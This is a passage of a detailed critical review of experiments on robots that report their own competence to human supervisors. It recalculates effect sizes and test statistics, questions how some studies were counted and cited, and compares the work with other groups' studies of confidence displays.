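The grid was 31 squares long and 8 wide. The screen showed the robot, the goal, anything within range of the robot's sensors and any area it had already explored. The rest was dark. But the software planned its routes and ran its simulations on the complete map, so a report could warn participants about craters they had not yet seen. In Israelsen's delivery experiment, by contrast, everyone saw the map before deciding.

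Obstacles blocked the robot and craters ended the task in both driving modes. Debris threw the robot off course only in automatic mode. It could presumably throw the robot into a crater, because a robot that followed its plan would otherwise never have fallen into one. Participants therefore had a good reason to take over near debris, which they could cross safely by hand.

### What the points rewarded

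Participants began each task with 5 points, which counted towards a cash bonus. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. They lost no points for automatic moves, and their score for a task could not fall below zero.

Thirty manual moves therefore reduce the score as much as an abort does. If the route ran the length of the grid, a participant who steered all the way earned at most 2 points, the same as one who aborted immediately. The table below shows the average points for several strategies on two invented maps. On the easy map, the robot succeeds 90% of the time alone and 95% of the time if the participant steers for the ten most dangerous moves. On the hazardous map, it succeeds 30% and 80% of the time, respectively.

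| What the participant does | Easy map | Hazardous map |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves all the driving to the robot | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Steers for the ten most dangerous moves | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Steers for all 30 moves and never fails | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Aborts at once | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The best response to a low report was often to take over briefly. An attentive participant might have done this without a report, by letting the robot drive and taking over whenever a crater or debris came into view. The reports were probably more useful to people who would otherwise have switched on automatic mode and stopped watching.

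Aborting also became less worthwhile during a task. The 40% delegation threshold calculated earlier applied only at the start. After ten manual moves, a success was worth 4 points and an abort only 1, so the threshold fell to 25%. After twenty manual moves, an abort earned nothing.

### The conditions

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one kind of report and one kind of driver for the whole session. Informed reports were based on the outcome assessment described earlier. Random reports used one of the same five phrases, each equally likely, to imitate a robot that is bad at assessing itself.

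The good driver always followed its plan. The erratic driver chose a direction at random half the time, but some of these choices matched the plan, so it made the planned move 62.5% of the time. At each step next to a crater, it had a one in eight chance of driving in. After six such steps, it had a 45% chance of still being in the game.

The simulations behind the informed reports apparently left out these random moves, so an erratic robot could have "very good" confidence on a route that passed several craters but no debris. Breaking down the outcomes by both report and driver might have shown a larger benefit for people with good drivers, but the paper does not do this.

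Every participant also did a set of tasks without reports, and the order of the sets was random. This allows comparisons within each person, which Israelsen's four separate groups did not. But people who saw reports first may have stayed more cautious, or more trusting, in the tasks without them.

Participants first had to pass a short suitability survey. They then read about the scenario and the five phrases, took a quiz and practised once with a good driver. The researchers did not tell them which kind of driver or report they would have afterwards. The participants were 74 men and 81 women aged 23 to 77, with an average age of 45.

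### Fewer failures and more aborts

As the researchers intended, teams with a good driver failed much less often than teams with an erratic one (chi-squared 164.0 across 1,237 tasks). Chi-squared measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if the driver made no difference.

Conlon and colleagues found significantly fewer failures with informed reports than with no reports (chi-squared 19.8 across 904 tasks, p < 0.0001). Aborts increased when participants saw reports.

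The test covers success, failure and abort together, so a significant result does not show that more robots reached the goal. The invented counts below give a chi-squared of 19.7, almost the same as the published value, although the success rate stays at 65%.

| | Success | Failure | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report (620 tasks) | 403 | 155 | 62 |
| Informed report (284 tasks) | 185 | 45 | 54 |

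In this example, the reports turn about nine failures in every hundred tasks into aborts. Each of those aborts scores 2 points more than a failure, so the average rises by about 0.18 points per task. An abort scores 3 points less than reaching the goal without manual moves, so extra aborts raise the average when more than 60% of the abandoned tasks would have failed.

The researchers could have tested this by comparing the points participants earned, but the paper does not report them. Failures alone are a poor measure because someone who aborted every task would have none. Outside the game, how useful it is to abort depends on the mission. Aborting makes sense if the vehicle is expensive and can be sent out again tomorrow, but less so if it is searching for survivors.

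The paper also plots the results for random reports but leaves them out of its outcome test, so the test does not control for the effect of seeing any message. Even a comparison with random reports would be flawed. On average, two in five random reports were "bad" or "very bad", whatever the map. If the informed reports used those phrases more or less often, aborts could differ for that reason alone. A control that shuffled the informed reports among the maps would have kept the mix of phrases the same.

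### Recalculating the outcome test

Conlon and colleagues describe the effect of informed reports as moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22. Cramér's V converts chi-squared into a measure of association between 0 and 1. For a table with two conditions, it is the square root of chi-squared divided by the number of observations. Recalculation gives

V = √(19.813 / 904) ≈ 0.15

This is a small effect by the usual convention, in which 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. A V of 0.22 would require a chi-squared of about 44. The same recalculation for good and erratic drivers gives 0.36, close to the printed 0.35, so the error seems to affect only the result for reports.

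A second problem is that the test treats the 904 tasks as independent, although each person did several of them. Someone who often fails, or who aborts at the first sign of trouble, contributes several similar outcomes. The totals suggest that each of the 155 participants did eight tasks, which would make 1,240, only three more than the paper analyses. The 904 tasks would then consist of 620 without reports (four per person) and 284 with informed reports, which implies 71 people in the informed group and 84 in the random group.

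The correction depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from lasting differences between people. The paper does not report it, so the recalculation assumes a value of 0.2. With an average of 904 / 155, or 5.8, tasks per person, the design effect is

1 + (5.8 − 1) × 0.2 ≈ 2

The tasks therefore carry about as much information as half that number of independent ones. Dividing chi-squared by the design effect gives about 10.1 and raises the p-value from 0.00005 to about 0.006, which is still significant. The intraclass correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 before p exceeded 0.05.

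A design effect of 2 is probably too high, because the 71 people with informed reports also did tasks without them. Much of the difference between careful and careless people cancels out when the same people are in both conditions. If each person were equally careful in both, the design effect would be about 1.1 and p about 0.0001. The design effect would be higher if people differed greatly in how they responded to reports. The evidence for some change in outcomes is therefore fairly strong, but the change is small.

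### Trust ratings

After each set of four tasks, participants rated the robot's reliability and capability on a questionnaire called the Multidimensional Measure of Trust. They rated good drivers higher than erratic ones, by 1.0 standard deviations for reliability and 1.13 for capability. Ratings were slightly higher with informed reports than with no reports, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.25 for reliability and 0.06 for capability).

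The paper reports more degrees of freedom for these tests than there are independent ratings, which is impossible. Each person gave two ratings on each scale, so the comparison of drivers has 310 ratings and at most 308 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports about 1,150 for reliability and 1,093 for capability. Based on the group sizes inferred above, the comparison of informed and absent reports has 226 ratings and at most 224 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports 599.

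The likely explanation is that the data file had one row per task and repeated each rating on four rows. The t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Counting each rating four times roughly doubles it, so the recalculation below halves each printed value.

| Comparison and scale | Printed t | Recalculated t | Printed p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
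| Good or erratic driver, capability | 19.73 | 9.9 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Good or erratic driver, reliability | 17.5 | 8.8 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Informed or no report, capability | 1.55 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Informed or no report, reliability | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The near-significant increase in capability trust disappears. All the p-values are also one-tailed, so the tests could detect only an increase in trust, not a drop. Capability ratings rose by about 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.39, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in trust to a modest rise. Comparing each person's two ratings directly would probably have narrowed that range.

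Conlon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was partly to blame. They had assumed that people would count the robot's self-assessment as part of its performance, but participants may have rated only its driving. The large difference in trust between good and erratic drivers fits this explanation, and it shows that the questionnaire could detect a difference when participants had reason to trust one driver more than another.

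Reports can be useful without raising average trust, so a better test would be whether they widened the gap between the ratings of good and erratic drivers. Informed reports could hardly have widened that gap directly, because they came from the same simulations for both types of driver.

### Control proportion

To measure reliance during the task, Conlon and colleagues calculated the control proportion:

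(robot actions − participant actions) / (robot actions + participant actions)

If the robot makes 20 moves and the participant 10, the result is 0.33. A value of +1 means the robot did all the driving, and −1 means the participant did. The researchers based the measure partly on earlier work by de Visser and colleagues. They call it "objective trust", although it also reflects the cost of manual moves and the participant's confidence in their own driving.

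Participants steered more when the robot reported low competence. Across all reports, the control proportion for "very bad" and "bad" reports differed significantly from that for "fair", "good" and "very good" ones. Among informed reports alone, the proportion differed between the two lowest phrases and the two highest.

The pattern across all reports is consistent with the game's payoffs. In the earlier conversion of phrases to success rates, "fair" started at 46%, just above the 40% threshold for leaving the robot to drive. It therefore made sense to let the robot drive after a report of "fair" and to take over or abort after a report of "bad".

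The paper prints the test results as "F(4,52.57)" and "F(3,29.04)". The second number in the brackets is normally the degrees of freedom, but here it is probably the F statistic itself. If so, a recalculation using the group sizes inferred above shows that the phrase accounted for about 25% of the variation in control proportion across all reports and 24% among informed ones, which is a substantial effect. Allowing for repeated tasks by the same person would reduce the F values but leave both results clearly significant.

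The first number in the brackets is one less than the number of phrases compared, so the informed reports used only four phrases. The missing one was probably "fair", which does not appear in the follow-up comparisons. If so, each map was either clearly favourable or clearly unfavourable for a robot that followed its plan. These maps gave reports a good chance to help, because participants with informed reports never had to interpret a borderline report.

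### Following random reports

The results for informed reports do not show that the phrase itself changed behaviour, because participants may have taken the wheel in response to hazards they saw. Maps with "very bad" reports were presumably full of craters and debris. Random reports separate the two explanations, because a phrase drawn by chance has no connection with the map.

Conlon and colleagues observed that participants tended to follow reports whether or not they were accurate. They give no separate test for the random group, but the combined figures support this observation. If participants had ignored random reports, including those tasks would have weakened the relationship between phrase and control. A rough recalculation, assuming the four informed phrases were about equally common, suggests that the phrase would then have accounted for only 5% or 6% of the overall variation.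 The reported estimate was 25%, which implies that random reports influenced people about as much as informed ones.

Following random reports could lower a participant's score. Suppose half the maps give the robot a 90% chance of success and the other half 10%. A participant who always lets the robot drive would average 2.5 points per task. One who aborts after "bad" and "very bad" reports and otherwise lets the robot drive would average 3.25 with accurate reports but 2.3 with random ones.

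Participants who followed random reports were not necessarily careless. The description they read presented the phrases as the robot's assessment of itself, and nobody had told them that a report might be meaningless. They each saw only about four reports, which gave them little chance to find out, and when they took over or aborted, they never learned how the robot would have done. The experiment shows that people will act on a bad report at first, but it was too short to show whether they would stop.

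### Autonomy despite "very bad" reports

Some participants still used automatic mode after "bad" and "very bad" reports, although much less than after better ones. Conlon and colleagues suggest looking for a bias towards automation when a robot reports on itself, but there are also less worrying explanations for this result.

The report described the whole route, while participants chose who should drive each part. A route could get a "very bad" rating because of one patch of debris between craters and still have long safe stretches. The sensible strategy was to let the robot drive the safe stretches for free and steer only past the craters. Someone who steered for ten moves out of thirty would have a control proportion of 0.33 and appear fairly trusting, even though they never let the robot drive the dangerous part.

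A cautious participant can also score as fully reliant on this measure. If a participant let the robot drive five squares and then aborted, the control proportion would be +1, the same as if they had let it drive all the way to the goal. If they aborted before the first move, there would be no actions to count and the measure would be undefined. The paper does not explain how the researchers handled either case, which matters because aborts became more common when participants saw reports.

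Erratic driving also inflates the measure. An erratic robot needs about twice as many moves to cover the same distance, because half of its moves have no consistent direction. If the robot and the participant each covered 15 squares, the control proportion would be 0 with a good robot driver but about 0.33 with an erratic one, so the participant would appear to trust the erratic robot more.

Another possible reason is that some participants were not paying attention. In *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021) tested 564 people in the United States using logic, honesty and time checks. They found considerable inattention even among Mechanical Turk's most highly rated workers. The quiz in the robot experiment came before the tasks, so it could not show whether participants kept reading the reports. If some did not, the measured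 effect of the reports would be smaller than their effect on people who read them.

Still, some of this reliance may have been misuse. By the earlier conversion, "very bad" meant a success rate of at most 16% if the robot drove the whole way. Leaving it in charge would earn at most 0.8 points on average, compared with 2 for aborting. The researchers recorded where every robot and participant action took place, so they could measure how often this happened by checking who was driving near the craters and debris, and by analysing aborted tasks separately.

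### Two papers on the same participants

Conlon and colleagues published two papers on this work in 2022. The results above are from the first, which they presented at a symposium in March. In the second, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, presented at a robotics conference in Kyoto in October, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) also discuss an online experiment on reports in a navigation task. They conclude that reports improved performance, helped people choose between driving modes and increased trust.

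The two papers analyse the same participants, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, describes one experiment with 155 people and lists both papers as publications from it.

Later descriptions could easily make this look like two experiments. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) cites one paper for better choices about reliance and another for gains in performance and trust. These are most likely the symposium and conference papers. Israelsen and colleagues cite the conference paper for its comparison of informed and random reports and say its findings are similar to those of the delivery experiment. That comparison may add something to the symposium paper's tests, but it comes from the same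 155 people.

The two papers also differ on trust. The symposium paper found small increases that were not significant, while the abstract of *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* lists "increased trust" among the results without qualification. A different analysis of the same ratings might explain the stronger wording, but there were no new participants to confirm the increase.

Counting the papers as two experiments would exaggerate the evidence. The printed capability result has a p-value of 0.06. If a reviewer combined it with an identical result from a supposed second sample, the p-value would fall to about 0.014, and the difference would appear significant without any new data.

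## Studies with physical ground robots

Both online experiments used simulated robots, so participants lost points when a robot failed, but nothing was damaged. The Colorado researchers have also tried competence reports on physical ground robots in three projects. Conlon supervised the robot himself in a laboratory demonstration, 21 people worked with one in an exploration study, and a crew used one to survey sites at a simulated Mars base in the Utah desert.

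The demonstration shows that a robot can correct its report when something goes wrong during a task, but not that operators benefit from the correction. The researchers have posted only the sample and aim of the exploration study. The university's account of the desert deployment contains no measured effects.

### When the robot issues a new report

In a simulation from their 2024 paper on updated reports, Conlon and colleagues sent a robot towards a goal along a route with a patch of rough ground and a wall, both missing from the robot's model. The robot reported high confidence at the start. It reached the rough patch after about 20 seconds and the wall after about 40, and from then on it had essentially no chance of reaching the goal. An operator who had only the first report would still have seen high confidence.

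Constant reassessment would solve this, but each outcome assessment took 46 seconds on average in the team's tests. The check that triggers a new assessment took 0.003 seconds. Once a second, it compares the robot's measured position with the model's prediction for that moment and calculates a surprise index, which is the total predicted probability of all positions less likely than the observed one. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, a robot exactly at the predicted position scores 1, a robot one standard deviation away scores 0.32, and a robot two away scores 0.046. When the lowest score among the robot's coordinates falls below a threshold set by the designer, the software runs a new assessment and reports the result.

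Conlon and colleagues compared seven thresholds in simulation. A threshold of 0 leaves the operator with only the initial report, and a threshold of 1 amounts to reassessing continually. Higher thresholds made the reports more accurate (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75) but took up more of the task time (correlation 0.86). The researchers suggest that a Mars rover might need a high threshold to catch surprises early, while a food delivery robot might do better with a low one to avoid needless stops.

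They chose a threshold of 0.05 for the demonstration, but even that low value could cause many false alarms. If the model were exactly right and errors in the two horizontal directions were independent, about one check in ten would fall below 0.05 by chance. A one-minute drive would then have about six false alarms, each followed by a long assessment. The simulations probably avoided most of these because the software treated every predicted position as uncertain by at least a metre. This also slows detection, because the robot has to be almost two metres from its expected position before the software reacts. If a robot that should be moving at 0.2 metres per second (an invented speed) got stuck, the software would take about ten seconds to react.

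The team also tested the check on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in a laboratory area of 4 by 10 metres. The robot drove about 4 metres per run, with 20 runs in each of three conditions. In the first, it crossed sandbags that its model included. In the second, it crossed the same sandbags, but its model did not include them. In the third, a cardboard box blocked its path shortly after the start. The scores were significantly lower in the two conditions with unexpected obstacles, as they should have been.

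The robot's job was easier in the laboratory than it would be outdoors, because motion-capture cameras measured its position and printed tags identified the obstacles. Conlon and colleagues point out that a concrete block and a cardboard box may be the same size, but a robot can drive over one more easily than the other. If the robot mistakes one for the other, it will simulate the wrong obstacle, and a new assessment will repeat the mistake.

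### What happened in the demonstration

Conlon, the paper's first author, supervised ten runs with the Jackal. His screen showed the robot's position, a simple map of its waypoints and phrases giving its current confidence in reaching the goal within 100 seconds. He could also drive the robot by hand, using a PlayStation controller and video from its front camera. The robot could follow waypoints and stop in an emergency, but the researchers had deliberately left it unable to steer around obstacles.

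The runs used different waypoints but followed the same sequence:

1. The robot set off in automatic mode with high confidence, because its model showed a clear route.
2. A cardboard box appeared in its path near the second waypoint. The robot detected the box, added a copy to its model and stopped.
3. The model had predicted steady movement, so the robot's fixed position became more and more surprising until the software started a new assessment.
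4. The robot reported "very bad confidence", and Conlon drove it around the box.
5. He returned control to the robot, which assessed its chances again.
6. It reported "very good confidence", and Conlon let it drive the rest of the way to the goal.

The detection, simulation and display worked together on a real vehicle, and the reports changed in the right direction at the right points, which is a useful engineering result. *Quantifying and communicating in situ changes to robot competency*, Conlon's project page for this work, presents the benefit to users as the team's belief.

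The assessments were presumably much faster in the demonstration than the 46 seconds they averaged in the simulations, perhaps because less of the route remained to simulate. The 100-second limit covered both driving and assessment, so two 46-second assessments during the run would have left only eight seconds for driving, and the robot should not have had "very good confidence" after the second. The simulation average still suggests that an operator might have to wait a long time for an update.

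### Why the runs do not show a benefit to operators

Conlon had helped design the system and knew that the robot couldn't pass the box. The right decision was also the same in every run: take over at the box and hand back control afterwards. The study had no runs without reports for comparison, so even ten successes out of ten can't show that the reports improved his decisions.

Another operator might not have needed the reports either. The robot had already stopped by the time it reported low confidence, so the map would have shown that it was no longer moving, and the camera would have shown why. The report was correct, but its marginal value was probably close to zero.

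A better test would use problems whose consequences are hard to see. The sandbags could have created such a problem if they had slowed the robot by 10 seconds in some runs and 50 in others, and only the longer delay had made it miss the deadline. An operator would see a slow robot in both cases but should take over in only one. If people with updated reports made the right choice more often than people without them, the reports would have given them information they could not easily get by watching the robot.

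The "very good" report after the box may be more useful than the low one before it. Conlon and colleagues note that an unexpected failure can make supervisors less willing to rely on a robot later, whatever its ability. Someone who has just rescued a robot may keep driving it by hand to the goal, and a high report at that point could prevent such disuse. But Conlon already knew the rest of the route was clear and needed no reassurance.

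The demonstration also tested only the two extreme phrases. Each assessment in the team's main tests used ten simulations, compared with 100 in the online experiment. Ten are enough when a box blocks the only route and every simulated run fails, but too few for intermediate cases. Suppose the robot has a 70% chance of arriving on time and its score is the share of simulated runs that do so. On the 2024 paper's 0-to-1 scale, the correct phrase is "good". With ten simulations, the robot would report "good" only 47% of the time, "very good" 38% of the time and "fair" or worse 15% of the time, even though the task had not changed.

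The phrases also correspond to different scores. If the new scale is the earlier one compressed to run from 0 to 1, "very good" now starts at the equivalent of 0.5 on the old scale, instead of 0.75. Some robots that reported "good" in the online experiment would therefore report "very good" here, so it is risky to compare how people respond to the same words in the two settings.

### The demonstration's later citation as a participant study

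In their 2025 article on FaMSeC, Israelsen and colleagues list the 2024 paper among "human participant studies" with findings similar to those of the delivery experiment. They describe it as a hardware-based implementation in which success and failure had observable physical consequences. The entry in their reference list is the paper with the Jackal demonstration.

That paper contains no participant study. Conlon was the only supervisor, and the paper measured neither trust nor the quality of his decisions, so it could not have found the improvements in performance and trust that the article attributes to the delivery experiment. The paper lists "full human-subject studies" in more complex deployments as future work. The worst physical outcome in the ten runs was the robot stopping in front of a cardboard box.

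Israelsen and colleagues may have meant the 21-person exploration study, since they mention "navigation and search tasks" and that study sounds closer to a search than the Jackal's drive between two points does. This is only a guess, because their article doesn't cite that study. A reader who relies on the article will count three participant studies in favour of FaMSeC reports, but the sources it cites support only the two online experiments.

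### Twenty-one people with other work to do

Conlon's project page *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study in which 21 people used a live ground robot to explore an area. The robot predicted its competence before the task and updated the prediction during it. The researchers wanted to know whether this would help participants balance their attention between the robot and "adjacent tasks". The page says more information is coming, but it doesn't describe those tasks, the comparison conditions or the results, so the study isn't yet evidence for or against competence reports.

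Its question is still important because participants in the online experiments had no other tasks. An operator with other work has to look away, and might use updated reports to decide when to look back.

In a hypothetical example, a robot explores for 20 minutes and gets stuck once. An operator who checks it for 10 seconds every minute spends 200 seconds on checks, a sixth of the total, and discovers the problem after about 30 seconds on average. Another operator ignores the robot until it reports low competence. If the software needs 10 seconds to notice the problem and 46 to reassess, the robot stands idle for 56 seconds instead of 30. But the second operator spends only 10 seconds reading the report, which leaves 190 more seconds for other work.

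The arrangement is less attractive if the software sometimes misses a problem. A robot that got stuck unnoticed would stand idle until the end of the run, ten minutes on average. If that happened with one problem in twenty, the average idle time would rise from 56 to about 83 seconds. An experiment therefore has to measure the robot's progress as well as the operator's other work. Control proportion would miss the main effect because it measures moves rather than where the operator was looking.

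*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a similar study from another group, shows how researchers can set up such a test, although the robot's alerts were requests for help rather than competence reports. Twenty participants supervised a robot that used software built for underground exploration to explore a physical environment. They followed its progress on a map, decided whether its alerts called for action and, if so, placed waypoints to guide it out of trouble.

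Before the study, the researchers ran the robot without human help to find out where it failed. Its problems included narrow passages, deadlocks and aimless back-and-forth movement, which are harder for an operator to interpret than a box in the way. Trials of competence reports need the same kind of baseline. Without it, nobody can tell whether an operator who stepped in prevented a failure or interrupted a robot that would have recovered by itself. However, the participants' three jobs all concerned the robot, so the set-up only partly resembles that of the 21-person study.

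### The Mars Desert Research Station

*Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025, *IEEE Transactions on Field Robotics*) presents a study at the Mars Desert Research Station, a base in Utah where crews live and work as if they were on Mars. The university's public record of the article includes no abstract, participants, conditions or results.

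University of Colorado Boulder's *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (2024) describes the deployment in more detail. Pawel Sawicki commanded a crew of six at the station for two weeks. They had a four-wheeled robot weighing about 14 kilograms, meant to film different areas by itself so that the researchers could assemble a 360-degree view of the surroundings. Before each task, the robot analysed its internal models and reported whether it could achieve the goal, which included reaching the area, avoiding obstacles and returning before its battery ran out.

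The robot had some early technical faults but completed every survey that the crew requested. This is encouraging about the robot, but it doesn't show whether the reports helped. The robot might have been able to succeed at any site, in which case there were no bad tasks for the reports to warn against. Or the crew might have requested only surveys for which the robot reported good prospects, in which case the reports would partly explain its record. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing which surveys the crew rejected and whether the robot could have completed them, but the university's account covers neither.

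It is also unclear whether this is the 21-person study. The crew had only six members, and the project page for the 21-person study doesn't mention Mars or the desert, which suggests two separate studies. But the article could combine the deployment with an experiment elsewhere or include people outside that crew, so the two descriptions can't safely be counted as independent results.

### What physical trials add and what they give up

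In the desert deployment, the robot and its users faced conditions that an online game doesn't have. Crew members wore spacesuits outside, and Sawicki said one of the main lessons was the need to make the system robust enough for such work. When the robot had a problem, he couldn't phone Conlon in Colorado and had to send an email and wait. Competence reports could be especially useful to operators who have no expert to ask whether the robot can manage the next site.

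The risk of real damage also changes the operator's decision. In Conlon and colleagues' online game, a robot that fell into a crater was available again for the next task. A field team that loses its only robot also loses every survey planned for the following days, so a failure does the most harm at the start of a mission and less towards the end. The same report could justify cancelling a survey on the first day and approving it on the last. Researchers who treated all approvals alike would mistake this sensible change for growing trust.

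Physical trials also test the robot's model against ground that its designers didn't create. In the online game, a programmer decided what debris would do, and the simulations used the same rule. Real sand may behave differently from simulated sand, and operators may then receive reports with errors nobody planned. The Jackal demonstration tested little of this because its obstacles were tagged and its position measurements were precise.

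Studies with physical robots mainly have smaller samples and less control than online experiments. The online navigation experiment had 155 participants and 1,237 analyzed tasks, while the exploration study had 21 participants, enough to reliably detect only large effects. Each physical run takes time to prepare, and conditions may change before the next participant arrives. If a robot has early faults, as the one in the desert did, the first participants may have a worse experience than later ones, regardless of which reports they see.

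Random reports are also harder to justify as a control outdoors, because a false "very good" could send an expensive robot into a ditch rather than lose an online participant five points. Researchers could reduce the risk by choosing sites where a robot that fails would get stuck rather than fall, or by keeping a safety driver ready to intervene. They would also have to run the robot unaided on the tasks that participants cancelled, to find out which cancellations were right. This takes seconds in a simulation, but in the field each cancelled task would need a separate full run.

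## Experiments by other groups on confidence displays for vehicles and robots

Other research groups have also tested whether people do better when they know how confident a vehicle or robot is, with mixed results. Stated confidence helped online participants work with a faulty scout robot and helped pilots use an unreliable decision aid, but it made no overall difference to students choosing between uncrewed vehicles. Operators who saw a robot's confidence while it drove divided control better but also had a higher workload.

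Some of these displays tracked the robot's confidence from moment to moment, and others gave its confidence in one piece of advice, such as which vehicle to send. Few forecast how a whole task would go, as a competence report does.

### Advice on which vehicle to send

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 undergraduates to complete 200 simulated missions each. For every mission, the students had to choose between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and allowing for conditions such as rain. A software adviser called the Recommender suggested one of the two and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to accept its suggestion or pick the other vehicle, and then learned which was correct.

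For 67 of the students, the Recommender also gave a confidence label, either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students had learned in training that the labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. Each label appeared on half the missions.

| Measure | Without confidence | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 88% | 89% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 73% | 72% |
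| Time per correct decision | 11.3 s | 11.1 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.44 | 4.32 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.44 | 2.57 |

None of these differences was significant. The students did pay attention to the labels, however. When the Recommender was labelled only somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of its wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was labelled highly confident. But they also accepted less of its correct advice (87% instead of 91%), took 1.7 seconds longer and reported a slightly higher workload. Because the two labels were equally common, these effects roughly cancelled out.

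The delegation threshold helps explain why the labels had so little effect. With two vehicles and equal penalties for either mistake, a student who knows nothing else should accept any advice that is more than 50% likely to be right. Both labels were above that threshold, so neither gave such a student a reason to reject the advice.

The labels could still have helped students decide when to check the advice themselves. On practice missions without the Recommender, students chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time and took about 14 seconds. It would therefore have made sense to immediately accept all highly confident advice and work through the rest. But this would have gained them less than one extra correct choice per 100 missions, because they were already right about 88% of the time on missions with highly confident advice.

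The larger possible gain was in time, because students still spent about ten seconds on advice they could have accepted immediately. But they had no other work waiting and little reason to hurry. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that confidence may matter more when people have a second task. They point to earlier experiments in which participants with a second task benefited from alarms that distinguished "potentially too high" from "too high".

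More precise numbers might not have helped either. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An automated aid gave its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and none of these formats helped people use its advice better.

### Advice that is usually wrong

Confidence information was more successful in an aviation experiment that McGuirl and Sarter published in 2006. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, pilots dealt with in-flight icing with advice from an automated aid. Some saw a graph of the aid's current confidence, which could be high, variable or low, while others knew only its overall reliability. Those who saw the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice.

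In that experiment, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when its confidence was low. Low confidence was therefore a good reason to reject the advice, whereas the students' "somewhat confident" advice was still more likely to be right than wrong. The table shows how often a person with no other information would choose correctly in each case, assuming there are only two options and high and low confidence are equally common.

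| Strategy | Accuracy of 89% and 25% (pilots) | Accuracy of 90% and 60% (students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all advice | 57% | 75% |
| Accept only high-confidence advice | 82% | 65% |

Some pilots reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. Tatasciore and colleagues call this a problem because the advice was sometimes correct, which makes rejecting it a form of disuse. But a pilot who rejected all the low-confidence advice would have been right three times out of four. Rejecting a particular piece of advice was a mistake only if the pilot had other evidence that the advice was correct.

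### Forecasts on a monitoring display

A display study from the US Army Research Laboratory included something closer to a competence report. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 students monitor a simulated ground vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers. They divided the students into three groups of 15:

- The first group saw the current state of the vehicle's battery, mechanics, communications and perception.
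- The second also saw zones on the map where shelling, radio jamming or rough ground might cause trouble, and zones where conditions were favourable.
- The third saw all of this, plus a forecast of the vehicle's state at the end of the route. The zones were also more or less opaque, depending on how certain the information was.

The forecast and uncertainty markings brought no measurable benefit. The third group understood the situation no better than the second (p = 0.98).

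| Display | Trust before | Trust after | Workload (0 to 100) | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 54.6 | 52.7 | 38.1 | 66.5 |
| State and zones | 57.2 | 60.7 | 37.2 | 78.4 |
| State, zones, forecast and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 | 41.4 | 70.4 |

The differences in workload and usability were not significant. Trust changed differently across the groups on this questionnaire (p = 0.045) but not on another that students also completed before and after the task. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 students in the third group named the current-state icons, but nobody named the forecast or the uncertainty markings.

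The task gave the students little reason to look at the forecast. The eight questions that tested their understanding were almost all about the present or the past, such as which resources were currently green or what kind of hazard the vehicle had last passed through. A student could answer all eight correctly without the forecast. The students also could not reroute, stop or take over the vehicle, so the study did not measure reliance.

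With 15 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, and Boyce and colleagues describe it as better suited as a pilot. It also introduced the forecast and the uncertainty markings together, so a clear result would not have shown which one caused it. The study suggests that researchers testing a forecast need to give participants a decision that depends on it.

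### Robots that state their confidence in advice

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports an online experiment in which participants' decisions did depend on the robot's confidence. The analysis covers 140 people, who searched a simulated town in three missions of eight buildings each. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died and had to search the whole town again.

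About half the participants had a robot that was always right. The others had one with a faulty camera that failed to detect gunmen, so the robot sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Some participants heard only the robot's verdict. Others also heard its confidence (for example, "I am 78% confident about this assessment") or a list of what its sensors had detected. When the faulty camera contradicted the other sensors, the robot's calculated confidence fell.

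With the faulty robot, both kinds of extra information helped a great deal.

| Faulty robot | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |

The differences from the verdict-only group were significant for every measure except the share of advice followed. Someone who looked only at that share would have concluded that the information did not affect reliance.

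The table contains enough information to separate good reliance from bad. The robot was wrong about one recommendation in six. If people followed a share *a* of its right advice and a share *b* of its wrong advice, then

advice followed = (5/6)a + (1/6)b

correct decisions = (5/6)a + (1/6)(1 − b)

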